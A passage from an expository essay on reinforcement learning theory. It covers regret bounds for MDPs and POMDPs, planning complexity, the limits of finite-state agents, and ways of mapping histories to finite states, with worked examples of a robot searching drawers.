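A finite model can be too small for a task, and some patterns, like that of the lamp that lights only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, are beyond finite machines of any size. The square-free numbers form another such pattern. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. Suppose a second lamp is on at every square-free step and off at the others. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, its first twelve steps are

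1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0

with zeros at steps 4, 8, 9 and 12. A short program can control the lamp by checking, at each step n, whether 4, 9, 16 or any other square up to n divides n. To do this for ever, the program needs memory that can grow as n gets longer.

A finite-state machine that runs without input or chance eventually repeats itself, but the square-free pattern never does. If the pattern repeated every ten steps from some point before step 11, then 21, 31, 41 and so on would all be square-free because 11 is, but 81 is 9 × 9. The same argument works for any period p and any starting point. If n is a square-free number beyond the start and q is a prime that does not divide p, some number in the list n, n + p, n + 2p, … is a multiple of q² and so is not square-free.

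Adding randomness does not help. If a machine with finitely many states tosses coins and has a nonzero chance of producing the whole sequence, its chance of continuing to succeed must approach certainty the longer it succeeds. After a long enough run, it must always be in a state from which the correct continuation has a probability above one half. With only finitely many states, it must be in the same one at two of these steps. Two different continuations cannot both have a probability above one half from the same state, so the continuations from those two steps must be identical, and the sequence would have to repeat.

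It follows that, unless the agent's own actions supply the pattern, every finite communicating POMDP gives the first N terms of the sequence a probability that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The exception is needed because even a very small machine, such as a screen that displays the last key pressed, will show the square-free sequence if the agent types it. When the agent's actions do not supply the pattern, an agent that considers only finite communicating POMDPs regards this simple pattern as almost impossible, so it can have low regret in all of them and still behave badly when the pattern appears.

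This example proves less about the everyday world than it may seem to. A machine with 36 states can track the remainders of n after division by 4 and by 9. If it outputs 0 whenever either remainder is zero, it is right at 94% of steps. Tracking the remainders for 25 and 49 as well takes 44,100 states and raises this to 98%. A computer with a 64-bit counter is also a finite-state machine, and at one step per second it could get every term right for 585 billion years. Written as a table, that counter has more than 10¹⁹ rows, but the program has only a few lines. For an agent with limited time, the serious problem is that a list of small tables leaves out patterns that a short program could describe.

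### Finite memory in the agent

An agent may need very little memory even in an environment with trillions of states. When the key is equally likely to be in any drawer, no policy is better than searching the drawers in order, and the robot then has to remember only how many it has searched, a number from 0 to 40. The tiger problem has only two hidden states, but the agent may need to keep a count with eleven values.

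Vardhan (2026), in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, gives an exact condition for finite memory to be enough. The setting is deterministic, and the agent must respond to each observation with one action before it sees the next. Two histories are equivalent if the agent would respond in the same way to every possible sequence of later observations. A finite-state machine can produce the agent's behaviour if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes of histories.

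To prove this, suppose a machine with k states produces the behaviour. Two histories that leave it in the same state must lead to the same responses, so there are at most k classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, we can use them as the machine's states. Each new observation moves the machine from the class of the old history to the class of the extended one, and the machine takes the action the behaviour prescribes for that class. The number of classes is therefore the smallest number of states that can produce the behaviour.

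Vardhan applies this to an agent that reads a binary number one digit at a time and reports the remainder after division by 3. The new remainder depends only on the old remainder r and the new digit d, because it equals the remainder of 2r + d divided by 3. Three states are therefore enough, even though there are infinitely many numbers. For the digits 1, 0, 1, the agent reports 1, 2, 2. Division by 4 needs only two states, because the last two digits of a binary number determine the remainder and the agent only has to remember the previous one.

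Another of Vardhan's examples, an agent that outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square, fails the condition. Histories with different counts lead to different responses later, so there are infinitely many classes. An agent that has to mark the square-free steps also fails, because two histories of different lengths always require different actions at some later point.

The condition limits only the agent's internal memory. A commenter on Vardhan's post pointed out that the moving head of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is itself a finite-state machine. The Turing machine's power comes from its unlimited tape. Vardhan replied that if an environment records the agent's actions and shows them to the agent later, the two together can do things the agent could not do alone. Similarly, *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*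 models an agent's policy as a finite machine in order to infer its structure from its behaviour, but that choice does not make the world finite.

The robot in the flat can use its surroundings in the same way. If it leaves each drawer open after searching it, and nobody shuts any, the camera shows which drawers it still has to search. The robot can then search as well as possible with no internal memory.

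## What many states and hidden state cost in learning and planning

A robot that searches the flat's drawers in order needs very little memory, but it first has to discover that this policy is good. If it does not know the flat's rules, it must learn them by acting, which takes time and loses reward. If it knows the rules, it must still plan what to do, which takes computation. Hidden state and large numbers of states can make both learning and planning harder, but some environments are easy to plan in and almost impossible to learn.

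### Learning one state at a time

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent in an unknown communicating MDP. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, so they compare the agent with ρ*, the highest average reward per step that any policy can keep up in the long run. Regret after T steps is then

Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

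Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often each action has led from each state to each other state. From these counts it works out which MDPs are still plausible, picks the one in which an agent could earn the most, and follows the best policy for it. It recalculates whenever it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. If the optimistic choice is right, the agent earns as much as it hoped. If it is wrong, the agent soon collects the evidence that corrects it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

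Regret(T) ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A T log(T/δ))

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state and D is the diameter, the expected length of the worst journey between two states. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

A rough calculation shows where the factors come from. After N trials of an action in a state, the estimated transition probabilities are off by about √(S/N), ignoring logarithms. The agent loses at most about D times this error in reward, because it can get from a bad state to a good one in D steps on average. Adding the errors over N trials gives about 2√(SN). There are SA pairs of a state and an action, and the total is largest when each pair is tried equally often, T/(SA) times in T steps. The total loss is then at most about SA × D × 2√(S × T/(SA)) = 2DS√(AT).

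No algorithm can avoid depending on the number of states if it has to cope with every MDP of a given size. Jaksch and colleagues state that for any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20 log_A S and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP in which

E[Regret(T)] ≥ 0.015 × √(D S A T)

The flat has 4.4 × 10¹³ states. If the robot has 40 actions in each, the theorem requires a diameter of at least 171, which is about right for a robot that takes four steps to reach and change each drawer. The theorem then also requires T to be at least 3.0 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 9.5 billion years at one step per second. After that time, the expected regret in the worst case is still at least 0.015 per step. No algorithm can guarantee to reduce it to 0.001 in less than 225 times as long, about 2 trillion years. The published proof supports only about a quarter of the constant 0.015, because its last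 line applies the constant to a smaller product than DSAT. Correcting for this reduces the 2 trillion years to about 130 billion.

These figures are for the worst MDP with as many states as the flat. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner sketch its construction in a shorter version of the same paper. The states come in pairs, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. Every action that might take the agent from the state with reward 0 to the one with reward 1 has the same small chance of working, except for one action in one pair, whose chance is slightly higher. With the flat's numbers, there are about 418 trillion candidates for this action. The agent has to try each of them many times, because it can't use what it learns about one pair to predict another. In the flat, by contrast, a robot that has opened a few drawers has a good idea of how the others work.

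The upper bound is also a poor estimate of how long learning takes in practice. Suppose the three-state table for fetching the key from drawer 17 has three actions and a diameter of 2. The formula of Jaksch and colleagues then gives 550 million steps to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence. That is 17 years at one step per second, whereas a person could learn the same table in a minute.

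Later research has closed much of the gap between the two bounds. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) reproduced a lower bound similar to the one above and found that the published proof of a stronger one does not hold. Another algorithm has since lowered the upper bound to roughly √(DSAT), which matches the lower bound except for logarithms. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (2019) compares MDPs with contextual bandits, where actions do not affect later situations, to show how much of the difficulty comes from delayed consequences. Some algorithms achieve a regret of about √(SAT) in contextual bandits, but no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(HSAT) in MDPs with episodes of H steps.

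In a single MDP, regret can eventually grow as slowly as log T, at a rate that depends on the gap g between the average rewards of the best and second-best policies. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the best possible factor in front of log T is at most of order SA × D³/g². The earlier analysis of UCRL2 gave S²A × D²/g, which is larger when there are very many states. The new bound still grows in proportion to the number of states, and the improvement conjectured in the paper is only in D and g.

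To do better, the agent has to know something about how the states are related. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) removes the dependence on the number of states for a class of problems in which the state is a count that goes up or down by one, like the length of a queue.

Listing too many states also causes trouble. If a modeller uses four yes-or-no variables to describe the filing cabinet with the catch, the agent can never reach 11 of the listed states, so the diameter is infinite and the bound is useless. Jaksch and colleagues point out that UCRL2 fails in this case because it always treats each unvisited state as having the highest possible reward and every action as having a tiny chance of leading there.

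### Planning when the rules are known

An agent that knows the rules of a finite MDP can calculate the best policy by dynamic programming, the method Bellman introduced. It starts with any guess at the value V(s) of each state and repeatedly replaces it with

max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that methods of this kind solve finite MDPs in polynomial time, whether the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, discounts later rewards or maximises its long-run average. "Polynomial" here refers to the size of the full table. For the 40-drawer flat with 40 actions, one round of updates takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ calculations, or 20 days at a billion per second. With 60 drawers and 60 actions it takes 130,000 years.

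A factored description of the flat is short, but planning from such descriptions cannot, in general, be done in time polynomial in their length. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that for some very short ways of writing MDPs, no algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the input, even if the agent sees the whole state. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* examines MDPs written as a few lines per action, specifying when the action applies and what it changes. The complexity of deciding whether a good enough policy exists depends on what the agent sees and remembers, but the general methods for the resulting complexity classes take exponential time or longer.

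Hidden state makes planning hard even with a complete table and few states. The tiger problem has three actions and two possible observations. A plan for ten actions has to specify an action at the start and after every possible sequence of observations. That makes 1,023 choices, so there are 3¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 489 digits. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning for a fixed number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe such problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem somewhat easier, though still at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, which have no known polynomial-time solution.

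Planning in a POMDP is undecidable if there is no last step. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every finite POMDP and every target, whether some policy has an expected total reward above the target. This is true even when the agent observes nothing, so that a plan is just a sequence of actions. There are infinitely many sequences, and no general method can compute a limit on how long a successful one might have to be.

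| Planning problem, with known rules | Worst-case difficulty | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP given as a full table | Polynomial time | Number of states and actions |
| POMDP given as a full table, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Number of states, actions, observations and steps |
| POMDP given as a full table, no last step | Undecidable | No limit in terms of either states or description length |
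| MDP given by a factored description | Exponential time in general | Length of the description |

Undecidability matters less for an agent that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the hundredth step adds less than 0.0003 to the total, so a planner can ignore it and still come very close to the best policy. But no algorithm can always decide whether the exact best value is above or below a given target. Without discounting, even approximating the best total is undecidable in general. Approximation becomes possible again when the agent has to reach a goal and loses some reward at every step on the way. The worst-case running time is then doubly exponential, but a planner of this type did well on many test problems.

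### A safe that gives no hints

Suppose the flat contains a safe with two buttons and a secret sequence of 40 presses. If all 40 presses are correct, the safe opens and gives a reward, then locks itself again. Otherwise it resets. The agent can count its presses but cannot see whether they have all been correct so far. This is a communicating POMDP with only about 80 states. An agent that knows the rules, including the sequence, can plan easily.

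An agent that has to learn the sequence needs 550 billion attempts on average, because each failed attempt rules out only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible sequences. At one press per second this takes about 700,000 years, and making the sequence one press longer more than doubles the time. If a light showed whether all the presses so far were right, the safe would be an MDP. Every failed attempt would then reveal at least one correct press, and the agent would open the safe within half an hour.

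Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in 2016 that learning even simple POMDPs can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of each attempt, according to *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). Much of the research since then looks for conditions that rule out cases like the safe. Under the simplest of these conditions, the latest observation or the last few determine the hidden state exactly.

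A weaker condition requires only that observations carry some information about the hidden state. Suppose the safe's light shows green 60% of the time when the presses so far are right and 40% of the time when they are not. The agent can find the sequence one press at a time by entering the part it knows, adding a press and noting the colour. About 350 readings for each press bring the chance of a wrong conclusion about it below 1 in 1,000, so the agent needs at most 14,000 attempts for all 40 presses, which take six and a half days.

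Lee and colleagues attribute general results of this kind to Jin and colleagues (2020) and Liu and colleagues (2022). The bounds in these results depend on the smallest singular value of the table Q(o | s), which gives the odds of each observation in each state. This number measures how much, at least, the odds of the observations change when the agent's beliefs change. It is 0.2 for the unreliable light and zero for a safe that gives no hints, where every belief leads to the same odds. A light that is right 55% of the time has a value of 0.1 and requires about four times as many readings as the unreliable light. Lee and colleagues say that such results must depend on this number to some extent, and that the condition on it may exclude many problems of practical interest.

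The condition excludes the flat. When all the drawers are shut, the camera shows the same picture wherever the key is, so the smallest singular value is zero. But the robot can find the key by opening at most 40 drawers. An environment can therefore fail the condition and still be easy to learn.

Lee and colleagues relax the problem in another way, by letting the agent see the hidden states after each attempt. They have in mind robots that learn in a simulator, which records where everything is, and data centres, where nobody knows how long a job will run until it has finished. If the safe showed after each failure where the agent first went wrong, the agent would again need at most 40 failures. With X hidden states, Y observations, A actions and H steps per attempt, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after roughly

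(XYH⁵ + XAH⁴) / ε²

attempts. Nothing in this bound is exponential in H, but the number of hidden states is back, and the flat has 44 trillion. The algorithm also relies on a separate program to solve each POMDP it estimates, and this is the planning problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed to be PSPACE-complete.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to suggest which rules are likely before the agent has much evidence. This could help a robot with ordinary drawers, but the model's general knowledge would not reveal the safe's sequence.

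A safe is designed so that a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right combination. Most everyday objects give more feedback. A key that does not fit usually sticks at once, and a cook who has added too much salt can taste it before the meal is finished. The lower bounds prove that no algorithm learns every small POMDP quickly. They do not show that everyday environments in general are among the hard ones, although some are, such as those with passwords and real safes.

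### Learning with unlimited time

An agent that tries every sequence will eventually open the safe, but this would take too long to be practical. Similarly, the same learning policy can eventually get at least as much reward per step as any policy that a finite-state machine can carry out, in every finite communicating POMDP where the agent sees its rewards.

The agent can work through a list of all such machines, because each has a finite description. It tries machines from the list for longer and longer periods, acting at random for a while before each trial. In a finite communicating environment, random actions have some chance of leading to any given state, so a good machine will eventually get a trial from a state in which it does well. The agent stays with the machine that is earning the most, drops it if its average falls, and spends a shrinking share of its time on new trials. This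 doesn't contradict the result of Madani and colleagues, because the agent never has to decide that its current policy is the best.

However, the agent must be able to see its rewards. Suppose an agent looks at a coin and then covers it with a cup that it cannot lift. At each step it names a side and scores a point if that side is up, but it never sees its score. If it shakes the cup, its expected score falls from 1 to 1/2 per step and never recovers, even though the coin can still move from either state to the other. An agent that does not know what shaking does therefore cannot try it without risking a permanent loss.

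So hidden state alone does not stop an agent from learning in the limit. But there is no useful bound on how long this learner takes, and the example of the safe shows that no such bound could be polynomial in the number of states.

### Between small tables and all short programs

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in agent foundations, hopes for algorithms that run in a reasonable time and have provable regret bounds for a rich class of hypotheses, meaning the environments the agent considers possible. Kosoy thinks such algorithms so far exist only for poor classes, such as MDPs with few states. Some rich classes are out of reach, including the class of all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time. One reason is that this class includes the safe, since a program that simulates it needs only 40 extra bits to store the sequence. Another reason comes from cryptography, where a short,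 fast program can turn a secret key into a stream of digits that looks random. An agent that learned to predict every such stream would have broken the cipher.

Kosoy expects that some class between these extremes is small enough for feasible algorithms and rich enough to be useful. The argument is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, solves a wide variety of problems with fairly simple, general algorithms, which would be hard to explain if everyday problems had no common structure that made them learnable. This success is good evidence that many practical problems are easier than the worst case. It is weaker evidence for a class that somebody can define and prove a regret bound for, because a method can work on most of the problems people try without working on every member of any natural class. Kosoy admits to having only speculations about what the class looks like.

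Some bounds on learning replace the number of states with a measure of the agent's hypotheses. An agent that regards every table of transition probabilities as equally plausible cannot learn anything about a state without visiting it. If an agent's hypotheses connect the states, evidence from one state carries over to others. In 2014, Osband and Van Roy proved a regret bound for learning in repeated episodes that depends on two dimensions of the class of hypotheses. These dimensions can be much smaller than the number of states. One of them, the eluder dimension, roughly measures how many times the agent can meet a situation whose outcome its earlier evidence has not settled.

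Kosoy uses a simpler version of this idea, the prediction dimension, for environments without chance. In a sequence of situations, each a state and an action, a situation is new if two hypotheses fit the outcomes of all earlier situations but predict different outcomes for this one. The prediction dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every situation is new.

An agent has two buttons that affect a ring of 40 lamps. Whether a lamp is on at the next step depends on which button the agent presses and on whether the lamp and its two neighbours are on now. The same rule applies to every lamp, and the agent does not know it. The ring has 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion, but the rule has only 16 cases, one for each pairing of a button with one of the eight on-off patterns of three lamps. If each pattern also has a fixed value, and the reward is the average of these values over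 all lamps, the reward adds at most eight more cases. The prediction dimension is therefore at most 24, even with a million lamps.

Kosoy later extended the approach of Osband and Van Roy to MDPs with chance and without restarts, provided no action does permanent damage. Averaged over the agent's prior and scaled so that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

τ × D₁ × √( (D₂ + 1) × D₃ × (1 − γ) log(1/(1 − γ)) )

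as γ approaches 1. Here τ measures how much more an agent can earn from the best starting state than from the worst. D₁ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the possible odds of the next state after a single action. D₂ measures how quickly the number of distinguishable hypotheses grows with precision, and D₃ is a relative of the eluder dimension. The number of states does not appear, although it can return through the other terms. If all 40 lamps change at random at the same time, D₁ can be exponentially large. Kosoy's remedy is to treat the step as 40 smaller ones in which the lamps change one after another.

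These results show that learning need not take as long as visiting every state. They still assume that the agent sees the whole state, which Kosoy considers one of the less realistic features of the lamp example. They also bound regret but not computation. The algorithm behind Kosoy's bound repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. With 40 lamps, finding that policy by dynamic programming requires calculating values for 1.1 trillion states, even if the agent has already learned the rule.

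## Turning a history into a state

Defenders of MDPs point out that any environment, even one the agent can only partly observe, is an MDP if we count the agent's whole history as the state. But this MDP has infinitely many states, and most of the useful theorems about MDPs do not apply to it. To get a finite set of states, the agent has to treat some histories as equivalent. It then matters which histories it merges and how much reward it loses by merging them.

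### The whole history as the state

The argument has three premises. An environment is a rule e(o | h, a) that gives the odds of the next observation after any history and action. A modeller may choose what to call a state, and so may choose the history. And the next history is always the present one with the latest action and observation added to the end. It follows that

P(hao | h, a) = e(o | h, a)

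and that every other next state has probability zero. Only the present state and action appear on the right, so the Markov property holds. The agent sees its state in full, because the state is a record of what it has seen and done.

All three premises are sound. The argument also deals with the robot's misleading camera, because two histories count as different states even when both end in the same picture of shut drawers.

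Some theorems carry over to this MDP. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, notes that when the agent discounts later rewards, a best policy always exists and need not randomise. The value of a history under that policy satisfies

V(h) = max over a of Σₒ e(o | h, a) [ r + γ V(hao) ]

where r is the reward that comes with o. This looks like the equation that dynamic programming solves in a finite MDP. But as Hutter points out, the right side always refers to longer histories than the left, so there is no fixed list of values to update. An agent could look only a limited distance ahead, but the number of histories grows too fast. If the robot can search any of 40 drawers and either finds the key or does not, looking 100 steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁹⁰ histories.

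These histories form a tree whose branches never rejoin, so the agent can never return to a state it has left. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, would never count a transition more than once. Its regret bound is infinite because the number of states and the diameter are both infinite. Even theorems that depend only on the number of options an action leaves open can have different results on a tree.

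Treating histories as states can also make an easy problem look hopeless. The bird with three levers can learn the odds by trying each lever a few dozen times. But if the history is the state, every press happens in a new state, so an algorithm that estimates the odds separately for each state learns nothing from earlier presses.

So MDPs lose no generality if we allow infinitely many states, but the theorems in dispute require finitely many states, each reachable from every other. Anyone who uses the argument from histories to defend such a theorem is using "MDP" in two different senses.

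### What a finite set of states is good for

Michael Cohen, who argued against finite MDPs as the default in safety research, accepts that the whole history can serve as the state, so he objects to assuming finitely many states rather than to the Markov property. He suggests using the history as a natural alternative and assuming that a capable agent has some efficient way to plan over it.

Cohen thinks the main benefit of a finite MDP is that a planner does not have to evaluate the same plan twice. Suppose a flat has four drawers, and at each step the robot opens or shuts one of them. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible ten-step sequences of actions, but the drawers have only 16 settings. A robot that stores the best value for each setting at each step needs only 16 × 4 × 10 = 640 calculations. With 40 drawers, there are about 10¹⁶ sequences, but the robot can reach only 1.2 billion settings.

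But a person looking for scissors thinks of two or three likely drawers and never considers the billion other settings. Cohen expects that an advanced agent would similarly succeed by not evaluating most plans even once, so it would gain little from a method that saves it from evaluating them twice. He admits that this argument is small and disputable, and that it shows only that finite MDPs have limited benefits, not that they do harm.

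The argument does not account for how a finite set of states helps an agent learn. The agent can gather more evidence about a state each time it returns, but in a tree of histories it never returns to one. An agent can also reuse evidence in other ways, such as through the single shared rule in the ring of lamps. Still, every learner needs some reason to expect new situations to be like old ones, and Cohen's proposal leaves that to the agent's planning method, which it does not specify.

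Vanessa Kosoy replied that an agent could learn a map from histories to a finite set of states and then use the methods that work for finite MDPs. In general no such map reproduces the environment exactly, but Kosoy did not see this as a serious problem, because any practical learner must use approximate models. Cohen agreed that research on such maps had made good progress, but still thought that the maps mainly save an agent from repeating plans. To judge between these views, we need to know how an agent can find a map and what the map guarantees.

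### Choosing what to remember

*Feature Reinforcement Learning* looks for a map Φ that turns any history h into a state Φ(h). In chess against an opponent who never changes strategy, the current board is enough. Classical physics needs the positions of objects at two consecutive moments, since these give their speeds. For the bird with three levers, a count of the results from each lever is enough, and in a POMDP with known rules the agent can use a rounded version of its belief state. Using the whole history as the state always works in principle, but the agent can't learn from it.

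It is harder to find a good map when nobody knows the environment's rules. Hutter's 2009 method compares maps by how briefly they let the agent record its experience. Suppose the agent has seen n outcomes, each with m possible values, and value i has occurred nᵢ times. The number of bits needed to record the sequence is about

nH + ((m − 1)/2) × log₂ n, where H = −Σ (nᵢ/n) log₂(nᵢ/n)

The first term is the length of the sequence given how often each value occurs. It is small when the outcomes are predictable. The second term is the length of the list of frequencies, which n outcomes can determine only to an accuracy of about 1/√n. Hutter adapts this code to the states and rewards that a map produces, and the agent searches for the map with the shortest total length.

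For example, a robot pulls a drawer 100 times and gets a point whenever it opens, but the drawer sticks every second time. A map that sends every history to the same state makes the rewards look like coin tosses, and recording them takes 103 bits. A map with two states, "opened last time" and "stuck last time", makes the rewards predictable, and the record takes only 11 bits. A map whose states distinguish the last ten pulls predicts no better but has 1,024 possible states, and the list of frequencies alone takes thousands of bits. The two-state map therefore gives the shortest record, because it keeps only the information needed to predict the rewards.

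Whether a detail matters depends on the task. Hutter notes that small differences between images are irrelevant to a driver but matter greatly to someone buying a painting that may be a copy. A map that kept everything of possible interest would keep almost the whole history. The method also looks for states that predict the next state, which is more than an agent needs.

### Merging histories that are worth the same

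Suppose the robot searches for the key endlessly. One search of the right drawer always finds the key and earns a point. The flatmate then hides the key again in a random drawer while the robot looks away. To predict everything that could happen next, the robot needs a list of the drawers it has found empty since the flatmate last hid the key. More than a trillion such lists are possible.

The robot can remember much less and still act as well as possible. It can always search the lowest-numbered drawer it has not yet tried, and the value of its situation depends only on how many drawers are left. Merging all histories that agree on the lowest untried drawer and the number left gives 820 states. These states do not have the Markov property, because the next state can depend on which drawers the robot searched earlier. If 28 drawers are left and the lowest is drawer 5, the next lowest could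 be drawer 6 or drawer 9.

Hutter proved that the 820 states are enough anyway. For each group of histories and each action, we average the probabilities of moving to each group over the histories in the starting group, using any fixed weights. The result is a finite MDP that describes the real process inaccurately. But if the histories within each group all have the same best action and the same value, the best policy for this MDP is also best in the real environment.

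Agreeing on the best action alone is not enough. In Hutter's counterexample, an agent that cares only about its next reward is in a poor state or a good one, and has two actions:

| | Reward in the poor state | Reward in the good state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action α | 1/6 | 1 | Always the poor one |
| Action β | 0 | 1/2 | Either, with equal odds |

Action α is better in both states, but an agent that always chooses α is almost always in the poor state and receives an average reward of 1/6, while one that always chooses β receives an average of 1/4. If the weights come from these two experiences, merging the states makes β look better. The merger fails because the two states have very different values.

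Approximate agreement is also enough if it covers every action. Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted total when the agent takes action a after history h and then acts as well as possible. If any two histories in the same group have values of Q within ε of each other for every action, then following the small MDP's best policy loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

of the best discounted total. For the proof, let δ be the largest gap between Q and the corresponding values in the small MDP. An error of δ about the next step's value shrinks to γδ through discounting, and averaging over a group adds at most ε. So δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ). An agent that trusts values with this error can lose twice as much by choosing the wrong action. It can make the same mistake at every later step, which multiplies the loss by at most 1/(1 − γ).

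Hutter used this to show that every environment with finitely many actions has a small MDP of this kind. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent accepts a loss of at most ε′, then rounding the values of Q produces at most

( 3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³) )ᴬ

states, where A is the number of actions. The complexity of the environment does not appear. With γ = 0.9, two actions and an acceptable loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the limit is 9 million states. But with 40 drawers to choose from, it is about 10¹³⁹, far more than the 44 trillion states of the flat itself.

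One remedy in Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, is to split each choice into a series of yes-or-no choices. Six of these are enough to pick one of 40 drawers. If we adjust the discount factor so that six small steps discount future rewards as much as one original step, the limit falls to about 4 × 10¹¹ states.

The larger difficulty is that the map depends on Q, and an agent that knew Q could already act perfectly. Hutter concedes that such an agent would have no need for the small MDP. The result is mainly useful to an agent that searches through many candidate maps, because the agent can ignore whether the resulting states have the Markov property. If it has a good map, it can learn the small MDP by counting, as long as long-run frequencies converge and it keeps trying every action in every group. Hutter suggests that this may explain why learning programs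 designed for MDPs often do well in environments that are not MDPs.

These results support Kosoy's side of the argument more than Cohen's. A finite MDP can be a good guide to action even when the environment is nothing like one. However, the guarantee covers how well the agent acts, not how accurately the small MDP describes the world, so it doesn't support theorems whose conclusions depend on the MDP's transition probabilities.

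### A robot that remembers three searches

An agent state is the summary of its history that an agent keeps and acts on. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study an agent whose designer chooses this summary in advance. After each step, the agent computes its new state from the old one, its action and the new observation:

s′ = f(s, a, o)

If the robot in the flat remembers only its last three searches, it has 65,641 possible agent states, however complicated the flat is. This count includes the states at the start, when it has made fewer than three searches.

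The agent keeps a score Q(s, a) for each agent state and action. All scores start at the highest possible value, and the agent always picks the action with the highest score. It then updates that score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) + β/√N ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′, and N is the number of times the agent has taken a in s. The step size α shrinks as N grows. The term β/√N is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps trying an action until there is enough evidence that another is better. The agent also raises γ as it gains experience, so that after t steps it plans about t to the power 1/5 steps ahead. After a million steps it plans about 15 steps ahead. Planning 100 steps ahead takes ten billion steps of experience, or more than 300 years at one step per second.

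When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues prove that the agent's regret after T steps is at most

(120 √(SA log(2T²)) + 5τ) T^(4/5) + 4ΔT + (54SA + 18 log T) T^(1/5) + 2τ⁵

where S is the number of agent states and A is the number of actions. The number of environment states does not appear, so the bound would be the same if the flat had a million more drawers that the robot never had to open.

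The other two quantities measure how well the agent state suits the environment. The distortion Δ is the largest difference in Q, for the same action, between two histories that lead to the same agent state. It is the largest value of the ε in Hutter's theorem over all sufficiently long planning horizons. The averaging time τ is defined for the best policy that uses only the agent state. It is the smallest number such that, from any history and for every n, the policy's expected average reward over the next n steps is within τ/n of its long-run average.

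The regret in this bound is measured against all policies, including those with unlimited memory. Using a small agent state adds the term 4ΔT, a loss of up to 4Δ per step that does not shrink over time. Dong and colleagues show that part of this loss is unavoidable, because in some environments even the best policy that uses the agent state earns Δ less per step than the best policy overall.

In the endless search for the key, the robot does no worse if it remembers only its last three searches. The best policy is still to search the drawers in order and go back to drawer 1 after drawer 40, which only requires remembering the last drawer searched. The robot then finds the key every 20.5 searches on average.

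The distortion is still large. Suppose the robot's last three searches were of drawers 1, 2 and 3. If it has searched nothing else since the flatmate hid the key, a search of drawer 4 will probably fail. If it has also searched drawers 5 to 40, the key must be in drawer 4. Finding the key takes 18 more steps on average in the first case than in the second. The robot earns 1/20.5 points per step in the long run, so the two histories differ in value by about 18/20.5, or 0.88 points. The theorem's bound on the loss is four times this, or 3.5 points per step, but the robot can never lose more than one point per step. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing here, even though a perfect policy is available.

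Now suppose the robot watches the flatmate hide the key, but must search four kitchen cupboards in a fixed order before it may look for the key. A robot with full memory then goes straight to the right drawer and earns a point every five steps. A robot that remembers only its last three searches has forgotten where the key is by then, and earns a point only every 24.5 steps. It loses 0.16 of a possible 0.2 points per step, and further learning cannot help. The number of agent states is similar to that in the previous case, but here the forgotten information would have changed what the robot does.

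The bound also takes a very long time to become informative. With 65,641 agent states and 40 actions, its first term stays above one point per step for about 7 × 10³¹ steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that regret bounds of this kind tend to be "very weak" and do not predict actual performance.

They did, however, test the agent in a small simulation of a service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service costs the station nothing and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step, while fast service always takes one step and costs 50 cents. The number of new customers depends on the longest wait among the last twelve, but the agent state records only whether a customer is present. Always using slow service earns about 9 cents per step, and always using fast service earns 50 cents. Two simpler agents kept using slow service. One assumed that the arrival rate would not change.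 The other tried a little fast service, which brought in too few extra customers to pay for itself, because one long wait in twelve is enough to keep arrivals low.

Averaged over 200 simulations, the new agent eventually learned to earn more, although it could not see the reputation it was improving. This is evidence that a very small agent state can be enough in practice. But the agent learned extremely slowly with the settings used in the proof, and reached a reasonable speed only after the researchers replaced them. The best policy is also the same whatever the station's reputation, so the example is closer to searching the drawers in order than to remembering where the flatmate put the key.

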